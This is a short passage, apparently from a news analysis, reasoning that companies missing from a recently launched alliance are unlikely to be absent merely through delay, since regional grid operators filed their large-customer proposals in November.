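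Delay has become a less likely explanation for the absences since September. Eleven weeks after the launch, no large absentee appears to have announced that it was joining. The regional grid operators filed their main proposals for large customers in November, so a company that wanted to shape those proposals through the alliance would have had to join before then.
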